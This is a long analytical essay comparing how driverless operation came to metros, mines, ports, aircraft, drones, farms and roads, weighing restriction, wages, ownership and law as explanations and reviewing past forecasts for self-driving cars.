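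A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre consulted manufacturers, surveyed pilots, held workshops and ran simulator experiments. The final report appeared on 18 June 2025, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Its main finding was that, with today's cockpits, even the cruise-only proposal could not be shown to be as safe as normal two-pilot flying. This does not prove that the proposal is more dangerous, and EASA adds that the conclusion holds within the limits of the research.

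EASA lists five main concerns: detecting that a lone pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between two pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. Four of these are about the crew's physical state or needs, and none is about whether the autopilot can fly the route. Because a lone pilot may fall ill, the aircraft must be able to manage without any pilot for a while, and an aircraft that could do that reliably would have little need for a pilot. Reducing the crew from two to one may therefore be almost as hard as reducing it to zero.

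A lone pilot is also a security problem. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew it into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. EASA wants any future "smart cockpit" to guard against such threats and monitor the pilot's alertness.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects that the cruise-only proposal is meant to extend the maximum legal duty periods by letting pilots rest more in flight. The unions have jobs to protect, but the study raises largely the same concerns about fatigue. Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, called the report a change of heart at the agency. EASA says the result was in line with expectations, and its rulemaking will now focus on introducing new cockpit technology in aircraft that still have two pilots. The agency would reconsider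 single-pilot flying only after data from those flights showed a safety benefit.

Airbus has meanwhile shown that automating the ordinary phases of flight is within reach. FLYER, a British aviation magazine, pictured an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots kept their hands just above the controls. In those trials, which Airbus finished in 2020, the aircraft found the runway with cameras instead of radio beams. This removes one restriction on automatic landing, the need for special equipment at the airport, but does not solve the problem of failures.

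### Garmin's emergency landing system

Garmin's Autoland is a certified system that can land an aircraft with no help from a pilot. Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, obtained approval for it in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. These are small aircraft and business jets, many flown by one person. A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, and it starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops touching the controls for too long. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

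AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the first real use of Autoland, on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks and Autoland engaged. They were conscious and could have switched it off, but they left it on because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. They watched it, ready to take over. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and the aircraft flew again the next day.

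During the approach, an automated voice wrongly announced that the pilot was incapacitated, because the system cannot tell a conscious crew that leaves it running from an unconscious one. One broadcast put the aircraft two miles from the airport and 19 minutes from landing, far longer than a car takes to pull onto the shoulder. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to use any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. Controllers can empty an airport for one aircraft in an emergency, but they could not do this for every arrival.

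Daleo counted only this one real activation by October 2026, and two competent pilots were watching it. However, an emergency system does not need to be nearly as reliable as a pilot. Suppose a lone pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and the system fails in one landing out of a hundred. Both would happen on the same flight once in 100 million hours. The same system would be unacceptable for routine landings, because it would crash one flight in a hundred. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* notes that pilots cannot use the system outside an emergency.

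### Drones beyond sight

Aircraft that fly without a pilot on board carry no people. If a drone fails, it can land in a field or come down by parachute, and the people at risk are those below it and in other aircraft. London's driverless mail trains also carried no people.

Even so, the United States requires small drones to stay within the operator's sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, counted more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025. Under most of them, operators rely on receivers that pick up the ADS-B broadcasts of other aircraft. Operators can use cameras, microphones or ground radar to find aircraft that do not broadcast, but drone companies told GAO that these sensors work less well.

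In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, to replace case-by-case permission. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* sets out something very like an operational design domain:

| Condition | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Height | 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground |
| Place | An area the FAA has approved, with stated boundaries; take-off from controlled sites |
| People below | Five categories of population density, with stricter conditions as density rises; no flights over large open-air crowds |
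| Aircraft | Up to 1,320 lb (600 kg) including the load |
| Staff | For larger operations, a flight coordinator who can step in but needs no pilot's licence |

The proposal does not allow drones to carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). Its right-of-way rules have also caused problems. Drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, but crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would sometimes have to give way to drones. A mine can order every driver on its site to carry a position unit, but drone companies have no such authority over private pilots, who were using low-altitude airspace before them. The FAA reopened public comment on the right-of-way rules in January 2026. By law, the final rule was due by 7 December 2026, but four days earlier it was still under White House review (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline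 for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

European rules instead match the evidence required to the risk. An operator who wants to fly a drone beyond sight usually has to assess the people below and the other aircraft nearby, and the result sets an assurance level from I to VI. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), the maker's declarations are mostly enough up to level III, level IV needs a design check by EASA, and levels V and VI need a type certificate, the same kind of approval as a crewed aircraft. Estimating how many people are below is awkward because census maps tend to show shopping and industrial areas as unpopulated, though they fill with people during the day.

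Some larger aircraft have no pilot on board but are still flown by a person elsewhere. In August 2026 the American company Elroy Air flew a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft in Louisiana, a flight that AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) describes as a remotely piloted demonstration. In SAE's terms, full control from a distance would be remote driving.

### Mindell's argument and the replies

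David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a pilot, drew a general argument from such cases in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He held that automation seldom removes people from a task and mostly changes where they sit and what they do. The crew of a Predator military drone flies it from a ground station, often with many more people analysing the pictures it sends. To land in fog, some airlines chose a head-up display, which projects guidance onto glass in front of the pilot, who keeps flying by hand. Mindell considered full autonomy the wrong measure of progress. He thought the best design was usually partial automation that people could raise or lower as conditions changed. He expected the same of cars, and doubted Google engineers' plan to remove the driver altogether.

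Waymo's 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel count directly against that doubt. Robot taxis still depend on remote assistants, technicians and map makers, as Mindell's defenders can point out. But every machine needs someone to maintain it, so if any remaining human work confirmed his argument, nothing could refute it. A more useful comparison is how many people each machine needs. Airliner cockpits went from five people to two. Running 25 mine trucks around the clock would take 125 drivers, compared with roughly ten people in the control room for autonomous trucks at the staffing Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe. Extra technicians and pit staff offset some of that saving, but automation has plainly reduced the amount of human work as well as moving some of it elsewhere.

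Mindell's case is stronger on the pilots who remain on board. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Flying by hand at night with unreliable readings, the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people on board died. Automation had taken over the routine flying and left them with a rare, difficult task they had hardly practised. Mindell concluded that designers should keep people involved, but an advocate of full automation could equally conclude that a person who only watches makes a poor backup.

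Which of them is right may depend on the time available. The Air France crew had more than four minutes between when the autopilot disconnected and the impact, long enough for a calmer crew to recover. A driver supervising a car in traffic may have only a second or two, so a division of work that suits an airliner can work badly in a car.

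## Cost, ownership and labour as rival explanations

Airliners and most metro lines operate in restricted domains but have kept their crews, so something besides restriction must affect which machines lose theirs. This weakens the third premise of the domain explanation, that the early settings were automated first because they were easy.

Mines, metros and ports share other advantages that could explain why they were automated before cars. Their vehicles run for most of the day, so each one needs several drivers, and a remote mine has to fly those drivers in and house them. One organisation usually controls both the site and the vehicles, so it keeps whatever it saves by automating. Traffic law mostly does not apply there. In a mine or a port, the people near the vehicles are also workers whom the company can train and discipline.

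### What replacing a driver is worth

Rio Tinto's expected saving from employing over 500 fewer drivers on its ore trains is more than $100 million a year, or about $200,000 per driver and $1.8 million for each of 57 trainsets. If a truck driver at a remote mine costs as much, the five drivers needed to keep one truck running around the clock cost $1 million a year. Pitts (2026) includes housing and transport for fly-in staff among the costs that add a significant premium to every tonne. Automation would save less in wages on a tractor, which may work only a few hundred hours a year, and none on a private car driven by its owner.

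The saving on drivers has to cover the equipment on each vehicle and the fixed cost of the site's system. Let w be the yearly cost of drivers per vehicle, c the yearly cost of equipping and supporting a driverless one, and F the yearly cost of the radio network, maps and control room. The smallest fleet that breaks even is then

n = F / (w − c)

Suppose automating a mine's trucks costs a fixed $7 million a year plus $300,000 a year per truck (both figures are invented). A mine that spends $1 million a year per truck on drivers breaks even at 10 trucks. If drivers cost half as much, it needs 35 trucks. If they cost $300,000 or less per truck, no fleet is large enough to break even.

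Early adoption in mining fits this calculation. Australia had 25 mines with driverless trucks in 2022, compared with 19 in the rest of the world, according to S&P Global (2023). Adoption is also concentrated at large sites. Ten of the almost 300 mines with autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely operated machines have 30% of the equipment, Mining Technology reports.

High wages do not explain the later growth in China, where drivers earn much less than in Australia. By July 2025 one Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420 autonomous trucks, more than the 360 that Mining Technology counted across all of BHP. Under the formula, automation can still be worthwhile when wages are low if the fleet is very large or the equipment is cheap. Both conditions probably apply in China, though the manufacturers' costs are not public.

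Elsewhere, high wages have not been enough. American airlines employ more than ten pilots per aircraft and typically pay them over $200,000 a year, so an airliner's crew costs at least twice as much as a haul truck's. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2026) notes that autonomous trucks could run almost continuously, whereas the law limits a driver's hours, and that long-haul companies struggle to find and keep drivers. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, whose combined pay exceeds $100 billion a year. Mines had driverless trucks first, although no group of mines could offer developers a market that large.

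The saving on a metro is more moderate. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* analysed 23 lines and found that unattended trains could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%, though the wage bill falls by less where the remaining staff earn more. Seven metros reported higher capital costs, and two estimated a return of 10% to 15% a year on the investment. Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their performance, found that some lines able to run unattended keep an attendant on every train for reasons other than running it. These operators give up much of the wage saving, so they presumably wanted the other benefits of automation, such as closer spacing between trains.

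### Deciding in advance what counts as restricted

The domain explanation becomes circular if a setting counts as restricted because machines work there. Restriction therefore has to be measured without reference to whether the setting was automated. The measures also have to describe the setting as it was when people did the driving, because operators add fences and platform doors partly in order to automate.

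Engineers already have suitable checklists. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, build on a German scheme that sorts a driving environment into six layers: road layout, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and digital information. None of the layers depends on whether a machine has ever worked there. Four measures cover most of what matters here, with one point for each that a setting passes:

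1. **Independent agents.** Fewer than about ten people or vehicles an hour, choosing their own movements, cross the machine's path.
2. **Untrained people.** Nearly everyone who might get in the way has training and permission to be there.
3. **Time to decide.** The machine usually has ten seconds or more between learning of a hazard and having to act.
4. **Safe stop.** The machine can usually stop where it is without creating a new danger.

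### Eight settings compared

The table scores each setting as it was with human drivers. A "high" wage saving is about $1 million or more per vehicle each year, "medium" is roughly $100,000 to $1 million, and "low" is less. The scores and wage bands are rough judgements.

| Setting | Restriction score out of 4, and what it lacks | Wage saving per vehicle | One owner of ground and machines | Who makes the rules | Driverless service |
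|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | 3 (untrained passengers at the platform edge) | Medium | Yes | Operator, with a rail regulator | Since 1981, on about 14% of lines |
| Container port | 2 (many independent agents, little time) | Medium | Yes | Operator, under workplace safety law | Since 1993, at a minority of terminals |
| Mine haul truck | 2 (many independent agents, little time) | High | Yes | Operator, under workplace safety law | Since 2008, at a minority of mines |
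| Ore train | 3 (untrained public at crossings) | High | Yes | Operator, with a rail regulator | Since 2018, on one railway |
| Public road | 1 (only a safe stop is usually available) | Medium for taxis and lorries, none for private cars | No | State | Since 2020, in chosen areas |
| Farm field | 3 (untrained walkers) | Low | Usually | Farmer, under workplace safety law | Small numbers, mostly with someone in the field |
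| Main-line railway | 2 (many agents at crossings, mostly untrained) | Medium | Often not | State | None in regular passenger service |
| Airliner | 3 (no safe stop) | High | No | State | None |

The eight settings make 28 pairs. Three settings have no established driverless service, so the three pairs among them have no order, leaving 25 to predict. The next table counts how often each explanation correctly predicts which setting in a pair had established driverless service first.

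| Explanation | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction score | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Restriction score, with a safe stop as a requirement | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Wage saving per vehicle | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| One owner of ground and machines | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The plain restriction score does no better than chance, mainly because airliners and farm fields score as high as metros. Making the safe stop a requirement moves airliners to the bottom and improves the result a lot. This change is well justified because SAE's definition of Level 4 requires a minimal risk condition, but it is still a correction made after seeing the results. Three of the six remaining errors involve farm machinery.

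Ownership predicts the wrong order for only one pair, placing farm fields ahead of public roads. However, it gives no prediction for half the pairs, so it can't explain why metros were automated 37 years before ore trains. Legal control follows ownership too closely in these eight cases to test separately. With so few cases, changing one score can shift several pairs, so the counts support only rough conclusions.

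### Cases where some of the causes are equal

Comparisons within one company or industry are more informative because they hold several causes constant. In Sydney, the state government owns both the old suburban railway and a metro line that opened in 2019. The metro has no drivers, while the suburban trains carry a driver and a guard, which Transport for NSW's *Sydney Trains Performance Comparison to International Benchmarking Groups 2020* (2020) identifies as a key reason for their high costs. Removing staff would therefore have saved more per train on the railway that kept them. But the metro was both new and fully separated, so this comparison does not separate the effect of closed track from the effect of building from scratch.

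A study for the Danish Ministry of Transport found that staff savings made a strong case for driverless suburban trains in Copenhagen even if passenger numbers never grew, but those trains still have drivers.

Mines offer a cleaner test because the owner, the law and the local wage level are the same for haulage and other jobs at the same mine. The trade magazine Mine attributes the early automation of haulage to repeatable routes in a controlled environment, in contrast to less predictable work such as drilling, blasting and maintenance. However, a mine has far more haul trucks than drills or graders, so the cost of automating haulage is spread over more machines.

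An underground loader can drive itself but needs a remote operator for the harder task of filling its bucket. Because the same machine does both tasks, neither wages nor ownership can explain why only the driving was automated. This is the best evidence that ease of automation matters, although it shows the effect of an easy task more than that of an enclosed place.

Adoption of milking robots varies widely between countries. *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 30% of dairy farms in Iceland and Sweden had them, against 7% in Britain and Canada, 3% in the United States and less than 1% in Australia and New Zealand. The setting is similar in all of these countries, with the robot working at a fixed station. Differences in labour costs, herd size and grazing probably account for most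 of the gap, and none of these has much to do with how hard the task is for the robot.

The telephone exchange is a harder case for every explanation in the table. In a manual exchange, trained staff worked indoors at one narrow job, connecting calls. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had a single management, plenty of capital and its own equipment factories. In the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and operators were more than half its workforce. Yet AT&T did not convert its last manual exchange, on a Californian island, until 1978, about 90 years after the invention of automatic switching in 1889 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

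Two reasons have been given for AT&T's gradual adoption of automatic telephone switching. First, operators' work affected prices, billing, accounting, equipment and customer service, so AT&T had to change all of these before the new switches paid off. Second, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. An exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and almost 50 million for 10,000. Manual switching therefore became unmanageable in cities long before it caused trouble in small towns, where much of the population lived.

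AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have weakened its motive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged investment in equipment, because AT&T could use that investment to justify higher charges.

Another possible cause is how much the worker does besides driving or flying. A haul truck driver mostly drives, and digging, dispatching and maintenance can continue much as before without one. A metro driver may also close the doors and lead an evacuation, and a pilot handles failures. Drivers are easier to remove when few other people depend on what they do.

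### Farm machinery and the law

Some people expected driverless vehicles in farm fields before they appeared on public roads. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues trace this view to a 2017 House of Lords report, among other sources. The forecast follows from the domain explanation, because any other vehicle in a field probably belongs to the same farmer, and a slow machine can stop when it detects a person or an animal. It was made before the result was known, and so far it looks wrong. Robot taxis already carry the public with nobody at the wheel, while driverless tractors remain rare.

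Part of the reason is that a field is more complex than it looks. Felske and colleagues point out that a farm machine has to do the work as well as drive, and that soil, crops and growth stages vary widely. They add a seventh layer to the standard description to cover the work itself. The restriction score above does not measure the work, so it probably makes fields look too easy.

Fencing the field would rarely help. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues priced a deer fence at about £11 a metre. Enclosing a square field of 4 hectares takes 800 metres of fence and costs £9,070 with one gate. Fencing a small English farm of 66 hectares would cost £136,050, more than tripling its total investment in autonomous crop production. A square site of 400 hectares needs only 20 metres of fence per hectare, compared with 200 for the small field. Large sites can therefore restrict access at a much lower cost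 per hectare, whatever machine they use.

Traffic law does not cover private land, but workplace safety law often does. California's farm safety code requires a self-propelled machine to have an operator at its controls. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the operator may be elsewhere on the vehicle or close to it, but must see its path and stay within 10 feet of the controls, and that the machine may not exceed 2 mph. In a 2022 decision on a tractor maker's petition, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board confirmed that the state's rules for autonomous vehicles on public roads do not apply to farm equipment on private land. A driverless tractor therefore cannot legally work among farm employees, even though a driverless taxi can carry passengers through San Francisco.

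The board has refused two petitions to change the rule, the first partly for lack of evidence on safety. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the state's advisory committee, says unions then asked for data from Californian farms, which nobody can collect while the rule forbids unsupervised machines. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner believes the rule doesn't apply to an empty field, because a field without employees is not a workplace, but the state's safety agency has not confirmed this. If the commissioner is right, a farmer could legally run an unsupervised machine by keeping people out of the field, which would also make the machine's task easier.

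Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues estimated the cost of supervision rules by modelling an English arable farm where a person attends to the machines for 10%, 50% or 100% of their time in the field. With full supervision, a 66-hectare farm grew wheat at a higher cost than with ordinary tractors, but a 500-hectare farm still saved about £11 a tonne because one person could watch several machines at once. *How Will Regulation Influence Commercial Viability of Autonomous Equipment* (2021), a study of American farms, also found that speed limits and on-site supervision can make the machines unprofitable. But it concluded that small farms could bear the rules better because they had more to gain from autonomy, so the effect of the rules on farm size is uncertain.

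Spraying drones support the same conclusion. They have spread fastest in countries such as China and Brazil, which have flexible rules on supervision and aerial spraying, and very slowly in Britain, which requires the operator to keep the drone in sight. Australian grain growers are drafting a code modelled on Western Australia's mining code, which does not require on-site supervision. Mining Technology credits the mining code with part of Australia's lead in mining, but Rio Tinto and others were running driverless trucks there years before it appeared in 2015.

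### How much each explanation accounts for

The ownership explanation had the fewest errors, but much of ownership's effect comes from the owner's ability to restrict the setting. A port company can put its guided vehicles in their own area, and a metro operator can add platform doors. Either change raises the setting's score to 4. Owners of a main line have only partial control of this kind, and nobody has it over a city street. The domain explanation therefore holds best in a modified form, in which driverless machines came first where one organisation could make the task easy and would keep the savings. The setting's initial ease explains much less.

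Wages explain little about the order in which different settings were automated. They better explain which mines automated first and why farms, with their short working seasons, have lagged. The law mostly explains delays, as with tractors in California and spraying drones in Britain.

None of these explanations accounts for robot taxis arriving before driverless trains on main-line railways. The most likely reason is that developers stood to earn more from cars. A railway that automates its trains saves only the cost of its own drivers and has to equip its lines one by one. A company whose software can drive a car safely can use it in many cities, so investors will fund far more development than any one mine or railway could justify.

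## Two routes proposed for cars, and the forecasts made

Engineers tried for decades to give cars the advantages of a railway. A motorway already excludes pedestrians and cyclists and separates the two directions of traffic. If it also guided the cars and excluded human drivers, an automatic car would have to handle little more than a metro train does.

### Highways rebuilt for automatic cars

General Motors presented a vision of driverless cars at the 1939 New York World's Fair. According to the history site Bunk, the designers imagined dispatchers in a control tower directing tens of thousands of vehicles by radio. By the 1950s engineers preferred a wire buried in the road, and the electronics company RCA tested one in Nebraska. SPIE's *Hands off the wheel* describes a test on 10 October 1957, in which an RCA employee drove with the windscreen blacked out and kept the car straight by watching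 a meter that picked up signals from the wire. A bell rang when the car came too close to the one ahead. The employee still steered, but the road supplied information that drivers normally get by looking.

RCA built a 400-foot prototype road with General Motors and the state. The Henry Ford's *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway* notes that the system was too expensive for practical use. Estimates ran as high as $200,000 per mile of lane, which might have added more than 40% to the cost of the Interstate network.

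General Motors studied the idea again in the late 1970s with federal funding that ended in 1980. In 1991 Congress told the Department of Transportation to have an automated road or test track running by 1997. The department formed a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and the Berkeley programme that Shladover helped found. Government Technology reported that the goal was to have automated highways in public use by 2020.

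The consortium demonstrated its work from 7 to 10 August 1997 on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 north of San Diego. According to the Transportation Research Board's review of the whole effort, *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), concrete barriers separated the test lanes from the rest of the road, and workers had set several thousand magnets into the pavement. Eight Buicks drove in single file, steering by the magnets, and members of the public could ride along.

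The main attraction was capacity. A lane of human drivers carries about 2,200 vehicles an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds. In the consortium's models, a lane of automated cars travelling in close files, called platoons, carried up to 11,000 an hour, or one every third of a second. At 100 km/h, the front bumpers would be about 9 metres apart, with roughly 4 metres between cars, which is too close for anyone to drive safely by hand. Automated cars that shared a lane with human drivers added little or no capacity in the models, so the benefit depended on lanes that kept human drivers out.

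State transport officials worried about the cost and practicality of building or converting such lanes. Road widening then averaged more than $1 million a mile, and far more in the large cities where congestion was worst. Reserving existing lanes would have been cheaper, but most motorists would have lost road space to the few who could afford an automated car. The safety case was also weak, because the roads that were easiest to automate had relatively few deaths to prevent. Urban Interstates carried nearly 15% of US traffic but had only about 5% of the fatal crashes.

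In December 1997, four months after the demonstration, the Department of Transportation told the consortium that it would withdraw its funding and turned to aids for human drivers, such as collision warnings. The review committee agreed. Menzies's *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program* lists among the committee's reasons that the consortium was unlikely to settle on a system within seven years, and that the department had asked it both to promote automated highways and to judge them. By then the consortium was proposing more limited uses, including driverless buses in maintenance yards and container carriers inside freight terminals. These are restricted settings with one owner, and Rotterdam's port had already been running driverless container carriers for four years.

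Highways lacked the arrangement that made restricted operation worthwhile in metros and mines. A highway agency would have paid for the lanes and motorists for the equipment in their cars, so neither had much reason to go first. The Interstate network was also nearly complete by then, and automation would have meant altering roads already full of traffic.

Eighteen years later, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank at the OECD, took a similar view of cost. In *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015), it judged retrofitting existing motorways with dedicated facilities "likely to be prohibitively expensive" and possibly unnecessary. It saw better prospects on new roads in rapidly urbanising countries, on existing carpool lanes between suburbs and major employment centres, and on routes with exceptionally heavy truck traffic. The risk that dedicated facilities prove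 unnecessary may matter more than their cost, because a reserved lane takes years to plan and build and loses much of its purpose if cars can drive themselves without it by then.

### Shuttles on lanes of their own

Low-speed shuttles needed much shorter lanes. ParkShuttle, a driverless minibus service that opened in 1999, links a metro station in Rotterdam with a business park in the neighbouring town. The vehicles follow magnets in the surface of their own lane and meet other traffic only at a few crossings. CityMobil2, a project supported by the European Union, demonstrated small automated buses in several towns until 2016. In Trikala, Greece, the buses ran through town in a reserved lane while staff watched from a control room.

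The Forum expected such vehicles to leave their lanes in stages. The first generation would run in segregated lanes at no more than 40 km/h, the second in bus lanes at normal city speeds, and a later one in mixed traffic within a defined area. Few places built even the first stage. A short route, such as a two-kilometre shuttle line, needs only a handful of vehicles, so it saves too little in drivers' wages to cover the cost of the lane, the magnets and the control room. The same break-even calculation had favoured automation in large mines.

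### "Something everywhere" and "everything somewhere"

Because dedicated roads were out of reach, cars would have to become driverless on existing roads. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith and Joakim Svensson of Volvo Group, the Forum's principal authors, described two ways to do this gradually.

In the first route, "something everywhere", a carmaker sells ordinary cars with driver assistance and improves it year by year, so that the driver gradually hands over more of the driving. Toyota had shown a version of this in San Diego, starting with blind-spot and lane warnings and adding functions until the cars drove themselves. The Forum found that established carmakers generally favoured this route.

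In the second route, "everything somewhere", a company removes the driver from the start but only in a few places, then adds more. New entrants to the industry generally favoured this route. The Forum's example is a developer that runs a pilot in good weather, at neighbourhood speeds, along a carefully mapped and monitored corridor on its own corporate campus. The developer then extends the pilot to selected streets in the local community, and later to a handful of other communities. As the technology and public confidence improve, its vehicles go faster and use more types of road. The Forum adds that a service covering many roads in many towns would still be Level 4.

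The driver-assistance route begins at Levels 1 and 2, while the "everything somewhere" route begins at Level 4 without passing through the levels below. The Forum therefore repeats the SAE committee's warning that the levels imply no order of arrival, but its charts make the warning easy to forget because they show each route running from Level 0 to Level 5.

The case for "something everywhere" is mostly commercial. Makers can sell assistance as an option on cars people would buy anyway. *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, an MIT research brief (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020), cites a supplier that promised a Level 2 system for less than $1,000. The maker also doesn't have to prove that the system is safe on its own, because the driver deals with whatever it cannot handle. It gains sales and experience immediately. Tesla's customers had driven more than 3 billion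 miles with its Autopilot assistance by 2020, more than ten times Kalra and Paddock's minimum for evidence on deaths. But a person was correcting the system's mistakes on those miles, so they are much better evidence of how safe the two are together than of how safe the system is on its own.

Equipment costs favor running driverless vehicles in a few places, since a taxi can work all day while a private car is in use for only an hour or two. If the sensors and computers cost $50,000 and last five years, they cost about $18 per hour of driving in a car driven for an hour and a half a day, and less than $2 in a taxi driven for 15 hours a day. A fleet operator can also maintain the sensors properly and give the vehicles remote assistance. The Forum points out that such services could reach people who cannot drive or cannot afford a car.

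Their weakness is the work each new place requires. Leonard and colleagues describe the detailed maps as costly to make and update, and warn that success in one neighbourhood does not mean nearby ones will follow quickly. They also cite a San Francisco case study, which found that automated taxis would struggle to compete on cost with private cars once remote supervisors, insurance, licensing and maintenance were included.

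### Asking a person to watch a system that rarely fails

The "something everywhere" route gets harder in the middle, when the system can drive for hours but still needs a person to catch its mistakes. People's attention drops during long, uneventful monitoring, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Google saw this early, when it tested a prototype around 2013. One person, alone in the car, slept for 27 minutes at 60 miles an hour on a Californian highway. Leonard and colleagues report that the project, which later became Waymo, gave up Level 2 for Level 4 after seeing how badly people paid attention.

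Better software can make drivers worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99 out of 100. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times better, it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, which for many drivers is less than once a year. A driver who has come to trust the car may now catch only 90 out of 100, so one mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles and the car is no safer than before.

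A Level 3 system has to detect a problem early enough to hand control back to the person. The Forum's list of future products includes a "highway chauffeur" that works at up to 130 km/h. At that speed a car travels 360 metres in ten seconds, and Leonard and colleagues doubt that available sensors reach far enough to give ample warning. In a traffic jam the distances are short and a collision would only dent the cars. Shladover wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that Level 3 might never happen outside such jams, and that he had heard some carmakers say they would not attempt it.

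Carmakers can reduce the problem by monitoring the driver. Cadillac's Super Cruise tracks the driver's gaze, and Leonard and colleagues consider it a successful design. The problem also disappears if a system becomes reliable enough to need no supervisor, but until then a company on this route has to rely on customers to supervise it through the dangerous intermediate stage. Companies on the "everything somewhere" route start with safety drivers, who also get bored, but these are employees whom the company can train, pair up and replace at the end of a shift. Once the safety drivers leave the car, a remote assistant usually has time to think, because the vehicle can stop and wait for an answer.

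### What the forecasts committed their authors to

Companies made the boldest forecasts, and most of them were vague. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2015 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla drivers would soon be able to sleep in their cars and wake at their destinations. Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, promised automated cars on the road by 2020. According to Leonard and colleagues, Volvo, Audi, Subaru, Mercedes, Toyota, Tesla, Waymo and the groups that owned Renault and Peugeot expected highly automated features around 2020.

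"Automated" could mean anything from a lane-keeping aid to a driverless taxi, so Ghosn's promise committed Nissan to little. Ford made a more specific promise in 2016, that a Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals would be in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021.

Shladover's 2016 article set out the staged path setting by setting. He expected these within about ten years:

- Garages that admit only automated cars, with narrower parking spaces because nobody would need to open a door.
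- Driverless low-speed shuttles in pedestrian zones, business parks and campuses.
- Buses and trucks with higher levels of automation on lanes that physically separate them from other traffic. Driverless ones would eventually follow a lead vehicle with a human driver.
- Private cars that drive themselves on designated stretches of motorway, probably only in fair weather and where engineers had mapped every sign and lane marking.

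He thought the motorway system would be the most widespread of the four. None of them was a driverless taxi on ordinary city streets. He gave 2075 as the date for cars able to drive in every situation, adding that they could come sooner, "but not by much". He had earlier said "after 2040", and changed the date when people began quoting him as saying 2040.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reprints them with their original dates. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

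| Event | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| A public motorway lane open only to cars driving themselves | Not before 2021 |
| Such a lane, with cars communicating and driving closer together and faster than people may | Not before 2024 |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 |
| Such services over wider areas in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 |
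| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 |
| Driverless package delivery in a very restricted part of a major US city | Not before 2023 |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves with no people inside | Not before 2023 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere, even within a restricted area | Not before 2032 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | Not before 2035 |
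| A major city bans parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area to give driverless cars free rein | Between 2027 and 2031 |
| Most US cities do this in most of their downtown | Not before 2045 |

A "not before" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early. Brooks's date for self-parking garages would still count as correct if nobody ever opened one. Of his predictions, only the one about a ban on human-driven cars has an end date, so only that one could be wrong because nothing happened. Each item on Shladover's ten-year list, by contrast, is wrong if it does not appear in that time.

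The taxi entries also depend on what counts as driverless. Brooks meant a car that drives without any human intervention, even remote. In 2026 he relaxed this for the fifty-city entry to allow remote staff, but not a safety driver in a front seat.

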